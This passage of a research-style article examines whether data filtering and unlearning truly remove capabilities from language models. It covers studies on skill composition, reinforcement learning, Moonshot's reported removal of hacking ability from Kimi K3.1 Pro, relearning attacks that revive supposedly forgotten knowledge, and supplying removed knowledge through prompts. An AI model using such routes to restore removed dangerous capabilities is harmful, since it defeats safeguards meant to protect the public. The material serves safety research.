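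Loula, Baroni and Lake made the SCAN test easier in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). They withheld combinations such as "jump around right" but let the networks see each word in other combinations. The networks generalised considerably, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned the rules. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to Lake and Baroni, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, so even a network that did well on it might fail elsewhere.

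Transformers can have the same weakness. In the experiments on chains of facts, a small transformer never learned to combine facts it had seen only individually, no matter how long it trained.

### Learning some combinations from others

Networks do much better when their training covers many combinations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested this with artificial tasks built from a fixed set of modules, each of which is a table of numbers. Each task is made by adding a few modules together, and the sum defines a small network that turns an input into an output. The network being trained receives the input and a description of the task, and has to predict the output.

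Redhardt and colleagues withheld between an eighth and 99.9% of the possible tasks from training and tested the networks on them. They scored the predictions by R², a statistical measure that equals 1 when predictions are perfect and is unrelated to the retained fraction R. With 16 modules and up to three in each task, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on the withheld tasks. They scored 1.00 when the task was described by a written instruction to use certain modules, and 0.97 when it was described only by a few examples of inputs and outputs.

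Larger networks and networks trained on more tasks did better. The number of training tasks a network needed to score above 0.95 grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that the number of artificial neurons a network needs to handle every combination grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Memorising the combinations separately would take exponentially more neurons.

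Even with 99% of the module combinations withheld, the network still gets plenty of practice with each module. There are 906,192 ways to choose six modules out of 32, so about 9,060 remain for training. Since each task uses six of the 32 modules, every module still appears in roughly 1,700 training tasks.

A filter doesn't remove combinations at random, however, and Redhardt and colleagues found three patterns of missing tasks that did stop the networks from generalising:

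- When a module was absent from every training task, the networks failed on tasks that needed it.
- When a few modules appeared only rarely, performance dropped noticeably. The researchers suggest that a network can simply memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module.
- When the modules fell into groups that never occurred together, the training data did not determine how to combine one group with another.

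Making a few modules unusually common did no harm, so an uneven mixture isn't a problem in itself.

A developer could aim for these patterns when choosing what to delete. In the recipe example, deleting the conversions would achieve little, but deleting nearly every mention of ounces might work. The third pattern is hard to create in real text because parts such as multiplication appear alongside almost everything. Redhardt and colleagues also warn that nobody knows the true parts of real data, so nobody can say in advance whether a corpus covers enough combinations.

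Adding more data of the same kind may not help a model rebuild a skill either. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations covered when training models on images. How well the models generalized to new combinations depended on the diversity of the data, not its amount. Language models probably get both, since large pretraining corpora are usually diverse.

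Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, tested language models on combining language skills, such as using a metaphor, in one short paragraph. GPT-4 combined five skills reasonably well, while smaller models had trouble with three. The researchers fine-tuned two of the smaller models on a small set of texts that each displayed one to three skills. The models then got better at combining four or five, even though none of the fine-tuning texts combined that many. Models fine-tuned on texts with at most two skills got better at combining three and four.

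They also improved at combining skills that were absent from the fine-tuning texts. The models must have known something of these skills from pretraining, so the fine-tuning had mainly taught them how to combine skills. In the formula, it raised c for these skills without changing their p. A developer who deletes every text that combines two particular skills can't assume c will stay low for that pair, because a model can learn to combine skills from other pairs.

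### Learning to combine by trial and error

After pretraining, most current models go through reinforcement learning. When a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to show the model how to do the task, so it might learn a skill that appears in none of its training documents.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this with functions that change strings of letters. If f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, then f turns "abc" into "cba", and g turns that into "ccba". The researchers first made sure that a model knew the individual functions, then trained it on some combinations with reinforcement learning and tested it on others.

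In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a model trained with reinforcement learning could combine functions in ways it had never practised, including chains of more than two functions when its training had not gone beyond two. It could also transfer this ability to a different kind of task if it knew the individual skills involved, even without practice in combining them. Training the model to imitate text, using the same data, produced none of these results. The paper's earlier blog version adds that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills only if the training tasks require it.

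The difference between reinforcement learning and imitation makes some sense, because a model can learn to predict a given solution by memorising it, whereas a reward for right answers favours any method that keeps working on new problems. Yuan and colleagues also saw large changes in how the model reasoned after reinforcement learning.

Other studies have found narrower effects. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained by reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often solved more than 69% of problems that used one of those skills, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that needed two at once. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five calculations. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the models had first imitated worked examples with two calculations, but otherwise it didn't help at all, even though the models could do each calculation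 separately.

*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) reports that four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, trained to write short programs, learned to combine skills entirely by imitating examples. Reinforcement learning preserved this ability but could not extend it to deeper combinations. A handful of examples was enough if there was no shortcut to the answer, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect. However, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning can build new combinations, but only if pretraining has organised the basic skills in a suitable way.

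The disagreement may arise because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. If c is zero, no attempt at a combined task earns a reward, however well the model knows the parts. A few worked examples may raise c enough for some attempts to succeed, and rewarding those successes can then raise c further. Yuan and colleagues started from a language model whose training data probably included many nested functions in ordinary code, so its c was unlikely to be zero.

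Large models usually have this head start. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined math problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. Models trained by reinforcement learning on single problems could already solve many three-part problems, and models trained on two-part problems did better.

| Model size | Three-part problems solved after training on single problems | After training on two-part problems |
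|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks improves the individual skills more than training on the individual skills improves performance on combined tasks. Some ways of combining skills remain difficult, however. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a puzzle that involves reaching a target number by arithmetic. The models first mastered solutions that split the work evenly between two smaller calculations. They learned long, lopsided chains more slowly and stayed unreliable on some of them.

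Filtering only the pretraining data may therefore not remove a skill permanently. The filter can remove every document in which someone performs the skill, but reinforcement learning can later reward the model for performing it, and that stage needs no documents for a filter to catch. A developer would also have to remove the relevant tasks from reinforcement learning. Even that might not be enough, because Yuan and colleagues' model transferred its ability to combine skills to a task on which it had never practised doing so.

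That transfer still required the individual skills. If a filter removes a part that nothing else teaches, p for that part stays near zero, and so does the chance of success. The easiest part to remove will often be a fact, such as the number of grams in an ounce. A model could learn it by trial and error only if it guessed right often enough to earn rewards. Deleting the facts a skill depends on may therefore work better than deleting demonstrations of the skill, at least for a model that can't look the facts up.

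O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered biology models without the usual post-training, so the low scores don't show how the models would perform after extensive reinforcement learning. The closest test of that used a much larger model and a different subject.

### The hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly three trillion parameters. According to the Kimi blog, it is a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computation spent on training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. Moonshot planned to publish the weights but first tried to reduce the model's ability to attack computer systems.

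According to Moonshot, as reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company noticed during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to train it for that. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, and to security tasks among those used for reinforcement learning. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

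Moonshot then compared this model with a version trained without the removal, using an in-house test of exploiting real, recently disclosed flaws. A model passed a task if it succeeded within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's reported scores for K3 and for a rival open model from DeepSeek.

| Model | Tasks solved |
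|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Chance is close to zero on a test like this, so R is about 0.90. Allowing three attempts makes the loss look smaller than it is. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the models would have succeeded in 54% and 43% of single attempts, and R would be about 0.78.

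The test was probably also very small. The four scores equal 7, 19, 17 and 18 out of 21, and among tests with fewer than 100 tasks, only those with a multiple of 21 tasks could produce all four. If there were exactly 21 tasks, the removal lowered the model's score by two tasks. The standard error of that difference would be about 11 points, larger than the difference itself, so the removal might have had no effect or a much larger one. The rise from 7 tasks to 17, however, is too large to be chance.

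That rise is more informative than the drop. The version with nothing removed gained 57 points over K3, and the released model still gained 48, about five sixths as much. If the security text and tasks had caused most of the improvement, as Moonshot's account suggests, removing them should have undone most of it. Either much of the improvement came from something else, or the removal was incomplete.

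General programming skill could account for much of it. Exploiting a flaw involves reading unfamiliar code, running programs, interpreting errors and keeping track of a long task. Moonshot deliberately kept the training for all of these. The test also supplied the program's source code and a short hint, so the model needed less prior knowledge. Similarly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did almost as well as unfiltered ones when the prompt contained the information they needed.

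Irregular's outside assessment of K3, *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), also supports this explanation. It compared K3 with the strongest closed models and attributed the gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations. Training on long tasks of any kind might close such a gap. In the simple formula with five parts, raising p from 0.80 to 0.96 raises the score from 33% to 81%. That still requires a large improvement in every part, and K3.1 Pro scored only 61% to K3's 56% on Moonshot's own test of long programming projects. The two tests have different scales, so this small gain is only weak evidence against the explanation.

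Security text that the filter missed could also explain the result. Moonshot found the security text inside general data, where it is hard to separate from the rest. For example, a software project's change log may describe a flaw while explaining the fix. Maier notes that the announcement gives no information about the training data, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much the filter missed. A model of this size might need very few examples to learn the skill.

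The removal also did not cover K3's pretraining. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, and Moonshot did not repeat that pretraining, so anything K3 had learned about security was already in the weights. K3's score of 33% may understate how much it had learned, because a capability can stay hidden until further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, the filtered models never saw the deleted documents.

The later training might have built the skill as well as revealed it. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how, because reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task gives a model a lot of practice in combining skills. If so, the released model's score should have risen during reinforcement learning even though none of the tasks concerned security. A rise would not prove this, however, because the same training could have been bringing out what K3 already knew.

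All these explanations predict a high score after the removal, so the score alone cannot choose among them. They would lead to different results in further experiments:

| Explanation | Experiment | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Search the mid-training data and tasks more thoroughly, and retrain | The score falls further |
| Knowledge already in K3 | Repeat K3's pretraining without security text | The score falls further |
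| General programming skill | Keep the security removal, and cut general programming practice too | The score falls along with ordinary programming ability |
| Combining learned in later training | Keep the programming practice, but use only single-step tasks in reinforcement learning | The score falls mainly on tasks with many steps |

Each of these would mean retraining a model with nearly three trillion parameters, and the last two would damage the product. Outsiders can do less, but TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported in November that the weights were public, so researchers can train the released model further and see how quickly its score rises. They would still need the version with nothing removed for comparison.

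*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. That is a narrower aim than removing the capability. By Moonshot's own figures, the removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, although on a test of 21 tasks that would be a change from one task ahead to one task behind.

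## Unlearning in a trained model: information hidden or removed

Removing what Kimi K3 learned about security in pretraining would require unlearning, unless the pretraining were repeated. Existing unlearning methods can make a model fail questions about the material it is meant to forget, but it is much harder to tell whether the information is gone from the weights or the model has just stopped using it.

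### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, raising the loss on the forget set. On its own this soon damages everything else the model can do, so most versions also keep training on the retain set in the usual way. One of them, gradient difference, minimises

loss = −L(forget set) + α · L(retain set)

A larger α protects the rest of the model better but weakens the unlearning. SCRUB, another common method, pushes the model's output probabilities away from the original model's on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. Random relabelling trains the model on wrong answers. RMU and circuit breaking scramble the model's internal activity instead.

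All of these methods can pass a test of the model's answers while removing little of the underlying information. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small change near a network's output can shift its probabilities sharply while the earlier layers keep working as before. Suppose a model gives the right answer a score of 6 and the only other candidate a score of 2, and each answer's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The right answer then has a probability of 98%. If unlearning subtracts 8 from the right answer's score, its probability falls to 2%. The model still computes the original 6, so any later training that cancels the subtraction brings the answer back. If one shared change suppresses a thousand facts, training that undoes it for a few of them could undo it for all.

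Something similar seems to be common in image classifiers. *Suppression or Deletion* tested 12 unlearning methods and, in most cases, restored most of the supposedly unlearned information from the networks' intermediate layers.

### Forgotten aeroplanes

Image classifiers also allow a cleaner relearning test than language models, because retraining a control takes only a few hours of computing and researchers know exactly which pictures belong to the forget set. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10, a public set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained a network with about 11 million parameters on all of them, then tried to make it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes, a tenth of that class.

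The researchers chose the 500 least typical pictures to unlearn. A classifier recognises an ordinary aeroplane whether or not it trained on that particular picture, so unlearning the picture would have no measurable effect. A control model trained from scratch without the 500 atypical pictures classified slightly fewer than half of them correctly.

Unlearning by SCRUB, circuit breaking or random relabelling lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to roughly the control's level. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained all the models for ten more passes over the retain set, which contains none of the 500 pictures.

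| | Accuracy on the forget set before further training | After further training on the retain set only |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearned model | About 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Retrained control | About 50% | About 50% |

Recomposition cannot explain the jump. The control had trained only on the retain set, so if that set held enough information to infer the labels of the forgotten pictures, the control would have inferred them too. Leakage would have helped the control in the same way. The unlearned model differed in having once trained on the 500 pictures, so its extra 50 points must come from traces of them that unlearning left in the weights. (The control's own 50% is closer to recomposition, because it classifies those aeroplanes correctly from having trained on others.) Rosati and colleagues showed that the form in which a language model is stored affects how fast it learns, but this matters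 little here because fast learning cannot extract labels that the training data doesn't contain.

The contrast also appeared when the forget set was 500 unusual pictures from all ten classes. The control's accuracy stayed very low, while many of the unlearned models again returned to nearly 100%. The effect was weaker on a set of larger photographs. SCRUB had lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs only to 86%, and further training raised it to 93%, while the control fell from 68% to 64%.

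A standard privacy test did not detect this, even in models that could recover almost every forgotten picture. The test uses a model's loss on a picture to predict whether the model was trained on it. It was right 52% of the time for SCRUB and 55% for circuit breaking, compared with 52% for the control and 50% for random guessing.

### How far the weights had moved

The models that relapsed had weights very close to the original's. Siddiqui and colleagues blended the original weights with those of a model unlearned by SCRUB, in various proportions, and every blend worked about as well as the two models. Blends of the original and the control were much worse than either model, even though the two models had started from the same random weights.

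This suggested moving the weights further as a remedy. One version adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. The table compares it with an older method that only continues training on the retain set, with a penalty that shrinks the weights.

| Method | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after further training | Ordinary test pictures after further training |
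|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking, 1 pass over the data | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Shrinking, 100 passes | 42% | 66% | 93% |
| Noise, then 1 pass | 44% | 61% | 90% |
| Noise, then 100 passes | 46% | 59% | 90% |

Adding noise prevented most of the relapse, though it left accuracy about ten points above the control's and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by three or four points. A hundred passes took about two and a half hours, compared with three to train the original model, so a developer with that much time might as well retrain without the forget set. But a single pass did almost as well, which makes the noise method attractive.

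### Training on some forgotten facts brings back others

Few people could afford to repeat a language model's pretraining to get a control. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a test that does not need one. They chose facts that are practically impossible to guess from one another. For example, knowing that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 does not help anyone date a different event. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of these facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the held-out facts had been removed from the weights, this retraining could not supply them. The test would not work for facts that imply each other, like the family relationships in the deep unlearning experiments.

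One dataset asked for the years of 20th-century events. Another consisted of exam questions, grouped into broad subjects with little in common, and a third came from the WMDP test with overlapping questions removed. The model unlearned the facts from plain sentences but answered multiple-choice questions about them. Deeb and Roger measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

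with both accuracies taken on the held-out facts, after the same extra training. They tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost no more than 5% of the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep. For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% in every case.

The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returns because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores would give a retained fraction of (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or about 0.81, so most of the knowledge would still be in place. The forgotten years still came back when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on other material had dropped to 25%.

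They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was still in the model. They taught a model invented birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then ran gradient difference on the upper half alone, so the birthdays had to remain in the lower layers. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell to 35%. After they trained the model on some of those birthdays, it scored 83% on the others.

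The test can miss hidden knowledge, though. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not reveal the rest. The test also provides little evidence about skills, because training on some parts of a skill such as programming would teach the others.

### The exception of the invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger also ran the main test on invented people with random birth years, which the model first learned through fine-tuning. In their first version of this dataset, some names appeared with more than one birth year, and the unlearned years seemed to come back like the other unlearned facts. After they corrected this mistake, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but it remained high for RMU.

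A recovery rate below 35% means a score below 35%, since the original model can't score more than 100%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same training. With test sets this small, these scores are hard to tell apart, so these two methods may have removed the birthdays rather than hidden them.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, researchers who test unlearning on invented facts taught by fine-tuning will overestimate how well it works on what a model learned in pretraining. The evidence comes from one dataset. Unlike the facts in the other datasets, its facts are both random and recently learned, and either difference could explain the result. Spreading invented birthdays through a pretraining corpus would separate the two explanations. Later experiments on invented authors also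 show that information learned in fine-tuning does not always disappear after unlearning.

### Related text and paired names

Further training brought back the forgotten aeroplanes when the model saw other pictures, and the forgotten years when it saw other years. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined how closely the new data must be related to the forgotten material to bring it back. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 model until it had memorised an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn the excerpt by gradient ascent and other methods. They then trained it on general facts about the main characters, written by GPT-4 and containing nothing from the excerpt. After this training, the model completed passages from the novel much more accurately than it had after unlearning, though how much it recovered depended on the unlearning method.

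To see why, they built a simpler case. A model memorised long lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark". They made it unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, then trained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony". The table shows how often it then produced "Anthony Mark".

| Further training | Pair occurred once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
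|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The new training text never included "Mark". Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not broken the link between them, so when the new training made "Anthony" likely again, "Mark" became likely again too. The link survived only where repetition had made it strong. A fact that appears hundreds of times in a corpus should therefore be harder to unlearn than one that appears once.

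Less closely related text worked less well. Lists of women's names brought the pair back 20% of the time, and gibberish 9%. English text ending in "Anthony" brought it back every time, but Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so only 9% of the time, the same rate as gibberish. So the result depended on the surrounding text as well as the key word.

### Topic or sentence structure

Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) made relatedness part of a public benchmark, BLUR. For each of three subjects, they prepared text closely related to the forgotten material, less related text, and meaningless Latin filler text. None of it contained the answers. They scored how much of the original model's answer reappeared, from 0 to 1. The figures below are averages over three unlearning methods.

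| Forgotten subject | After unlearning | After close text | After more distant text | After filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Hazardous knowledge (WMDP) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Famous people | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Hu, Kale and colleagues concluded that text on topics closer to the unlearned information brings back more of it. The results for famous people fit this less well, because text about films and celebrities brought back almost the same amount as the more distant text about car brands.

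In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that BLUR's comparison was unfair. BLUR trained the model for a fixed number of passes over text collections of different sizes, so larger collections meant more weight updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when it was measured. They repeated the experiment with equal numbers of training steps and took the best score from each run. Most of the closer topics' advantage disappeared, and for Harry Potter even the filler did about as well as the rest.

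They then tested a different explanation, that the new text revives forgotten answers when its sentences have the same structure as those answers. They took a model fine-tuned on TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and made it unlearn ten of the authors. The test asked for an author's full name, given a place and date of birth. One new training set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about the full names of different authors, in the same wording as the test.

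Training on the second set consistently brought back more names. After 50 steps of unlearning with gradient ascent, it revived the forgotten names within a few updates, while training on the first set never did. This is surprising because the first set contained those names, in questions such as where a given author was born, and the second did not mention them. A model that recovers a made-up name after training on text about other people must have kept that name in its weights.

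The answers all began with nearly the same phrase, roughly "The full name of the author is", followed by a different name each time. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured the loss on the phrase and on the names separately and found that unlearning raised it more on the phrase. This explains why training on the same kind of sentence about anyone brings the names back. A model that can't produce the phrase doesn't reach the name, and the training restores the phrase. The name then follows, much as "Mark" followed "Anthony".

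This may also partly explain the result of Deeb and Roger's experiment, where the questions used for further training had the same form as those in the test. It would not explain the aeroplane result, since pictures have no sentences, but a shared route to the answers could exist there too.

If repetitive wording is the problem, varied wording should help. Yoon, Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions in the forget set before unlearning. The model then forgot the names in fewer steps, and after 50 unlearning steps, training on questions about other authors no longer brought them back. Unlearning also did less damage to the model's other abilities. The average of three quality scores on questions about the remaining authors was 0.31 with paraphrasing and 0.16 without. A harder test would retrain the model on new data as varied as the paraphrases.

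### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Unlearning can also damage abilities it was not meant to remove. Xu and colleagues classified the results by whether further training restores the lost performance and whether the model loses other abilities along with the target. Developers want to remove the target permanently and leave everything else intact.

The researchers applied 100 unlearning requests in a row to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, using gradient ascent with different step sizes. The requests covered scientific abstracts and program code. They then briefly trained each resulting model on all the data targeted for unlearning. The original model scored 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

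| Size of training steps | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after further training | Retain set after unlearning | Retain set after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Medium | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| Large | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

The recovery on the forget set proves little, because the model had just trained on it again. The recovery on the retain set, from 14% to 65%, is better evidence, because brief training on the forget set could not have taught the model everything it needed for that gain. That ability must have survived in the weights while the model appeared to be ruined. With large steps, the damage was real and the model did not recover.

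Accuracy after unlearning hardly distinguished these cases, since all three models looked broken. Xu and colleagues found a clearer difference when they measured how far each model's internal activity had shifted from the original model's, averaged over the layers. The shift was about 10 in the two models that recovered and about 130 in the one that didn't.

They saw permanent, targeted forgetting only when they made the test easier. They used a method that updates only the weights most important to the forget set, then trained the model further on retained or unrelated text instead of the forgotten material. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9%, while accuracy on the retain set ended at 58.3%, seven points below the original. In their main experiments, training on a tenth of the forget set restored performance, so this result might not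 hold under that stricter test.

The right score for the model after unlearning is also unclear. A control model retrained without those abstracts and programs would still have read many others, and could probably predict much of the missing text. If the control scored 60%, for example, a model that scored 47% after unlearning would have lost more than it would have by never seeing the documents.

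### Training a new model on the unlearned one's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested an ideal version of matching the control more closely, by training a model that had seen the unwanted material to imitate one that never had. The imitating model still regained the unwanted capability after a little fine-tuning. Two models can therefore give similar answers while one keeps information the other never had, and no amount of training on the answers alone guarantees that the model loses that information.

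Copying in the opposite direction, from an unlearned model to a new one, worked better. The researchers trained the new model from random weights to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. Developers often use this method, called distillation, to make smaller or cheaper models. The new model learned the abilities that the unlearned one still displayed but not the ones that remained hidden in its weights. It had no old weights that could retain the unwanted capability, and it learned only from outputs in which that capability no longer appeared.

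A variant called UNDO requires less computation than training a fresh model. It mixes noise into a copy of the unlearned model, then trains the copy to imitate the unlearned model. More noise makes the removal more lasting but requires more training to repair the damage. On artificial language and arithmetic tasks, a model treated with UNDO at its strongest setting resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data. UNDO used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for that retraining and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

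Distillation takes only modestly less computation than retraining on filtered data, but needing fewer labels could matter more. A model trained on filtered data learns from every document the filter misses. A distilled model trains on the unlearned model's outputs instead of the documents, so the result depends on whether the capability still shows anywhere in those outputs. The arithmetic results are also useful because arithmetic is a skill, and Deeb and Roger's method can't test skills.

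UNDO also made unlearning more lasting on the WMDP test, but the comparison with perfect filtering comes from the artificial tasks. The version that uses less compute calls for further caution, because it trains a partly noised copy that still has something in common with its teacher. Studies of subliminal learning found that hidden traits pass most easily between models that share their starting weights.

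### Methods from 2026 that aim at lasting removal

Several newer methods aim for the same durability with less retraining. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly blends the model's weights with random ones, which resembles the noise that protected Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. It aims to slow relearning, which is a weaker goal than removal because, as Rosati and colleagues' experiments with *Deep Ignorance* showed, a model can learn more slowly without having lost any information.

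*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) examines which parts of a model's internal activity change during unlearning. Existing methods mostly alter the largest patterns of variation in that activity, and further training easily reverses those changes. The proposed method also alters smaller patterns, and the researchers report that these changes largely survive further training.

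*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) qualifies the advice to move the weights further, because the same distance could come from a precise change to the weights that hold the forgotten material, from random noise, or from damage to everything else. The researchers propose a score that compares an update's effect on weights important to the forget set with its effect on weights important to the retain set. They report that the score predicts resistance to relearning, and that a method based on it improves that resistance. Xu and colleagues' model is an extreme example, since its weights had moved a long way and it was useless.

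Checking such claims requires models in which we know whether a fact is present. *Compared to What?* (November 2026) builds some models that contain the fact, some that were never taught it, and others in which it is present but suppressed. The researchers then applied various tests for hidden knowledge to these models and to models treated with real unlearning methods, and the tests disagreed about the real methods.

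Under one test, a fact counts as removed if the model's internal activity has changed at least 1.5 times as much on the forget set as on other material. A technique that provably erases the information a simple linear formula can read from the activity failed this test. On one of the two language models, a version whose lower layers still held the facts passed it. The researchers had planned to compare all the methods at the same level of forgetting and general ability, but gradient difference did not reach that level on either model, and RMU reached it on only one, after extra training. They also found two silent errors in their earlier code that had changed every score based on the models' answers.

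## Recovering deleted knowledge by reading and reasoning

Relearning tests change a model's weights, but a model can also regain knowledge it lacks while its weights stay fixed. It can read the missing text in its prompt, fetch it with a search tool, or sometimes work out the answer from what it still knows. A test for hidden knowledge can't predict this recovery, because the missing knowledge isn't in the weights.

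### Putting the knowledge back in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that unlearning cannot by itself stop a model from doing what its developer forbids. They treat anything in a model's weights, in its prompt or available for retrieval as part of its knowledge, but unlearning changes only the weights. They call it "ununlearning" when removed knowledge comes back through the prompt.

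The paper's example is a model that has learned six features of animals. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and something big and striped that gallops is a zebra. Even if the developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can write that a "tiger" is a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove "striped" or "big" as well, but then the model could no longer recognise zebras.

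A better unlearning method would not help, because even a model retrained without the documents could use the same definition if given it. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect these filters to be imperfect because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. They ran no experiments, but *Deep Ignorance* reports the result their argument predicts. In its open-book test, models trained on filtered data did almost as well as models trained on unfiltered data once the prompt contained the relevant summary.

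One reply is that a user who has to supply the knowledge already has it, so the model adds less, much as O'Brien and colleagues argued about search tools. The strength of this reply depends on how much the user supplies compared with what the model returns. In the open-book test, the summary contained the answer, so the model only saved someone the reading. Shumailov and colleagues also describe a developer who deletes every text that uses the word "bomb" but keeps the chemistry. A user could describe an explosive by its properties in a sentence or two, and the model could combine that description with the chemistry it learned to recompose a procedure for making it.

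The reply is weaker still if the model has a search tool, because the user then supplies only a question. The model still adds only public information, but finding the right ten papers among thousands and understanding them may be most of the work of recovering the knowledge.

### What reasoning can and cannot restore

Without outside text, a model can recover only what follows from the knowledge it has left. If a developer deleted every statement and proof of Pythagoras' theorem, the theorem would still follow from basic geometry. The model would need more reasoning to reach it, but the developer could put it out of reach only by deleting some of that geometry too.

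Reasoning cannot, however, recover the result of an observation once all evidence of it is deleted. If every report of a shipwreck is gone, along with everything that depended on it, the remaining documents are equally consistent with the ship having sunk a week later. If they leave k dates equally likely, even a perfect reasoner will pick the right one only 1/k of the time. That is chance on a test with k options, so R is 0 however long the model reasons.

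Many observed facts can also be worked out from other knowledge. Someone with good tables of the Moon's orbit can calculate the date of an eclipse that nobody recorded, and GPT-3.5 identified an unnamed city as Paris after being trained on its distances to other cities. Deleting an observed fact therefore prevents a model from recovering it by reasoning only if the remaining laws and data don't determine it.

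### A proof that was in no document

Mathematics provides the clearest evidence of how far a strong model can get beyond its training documents. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, Leslie Valiant's conjecture from the 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls the conjecture a central algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

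The conjecture concerns two quantities that a computer can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

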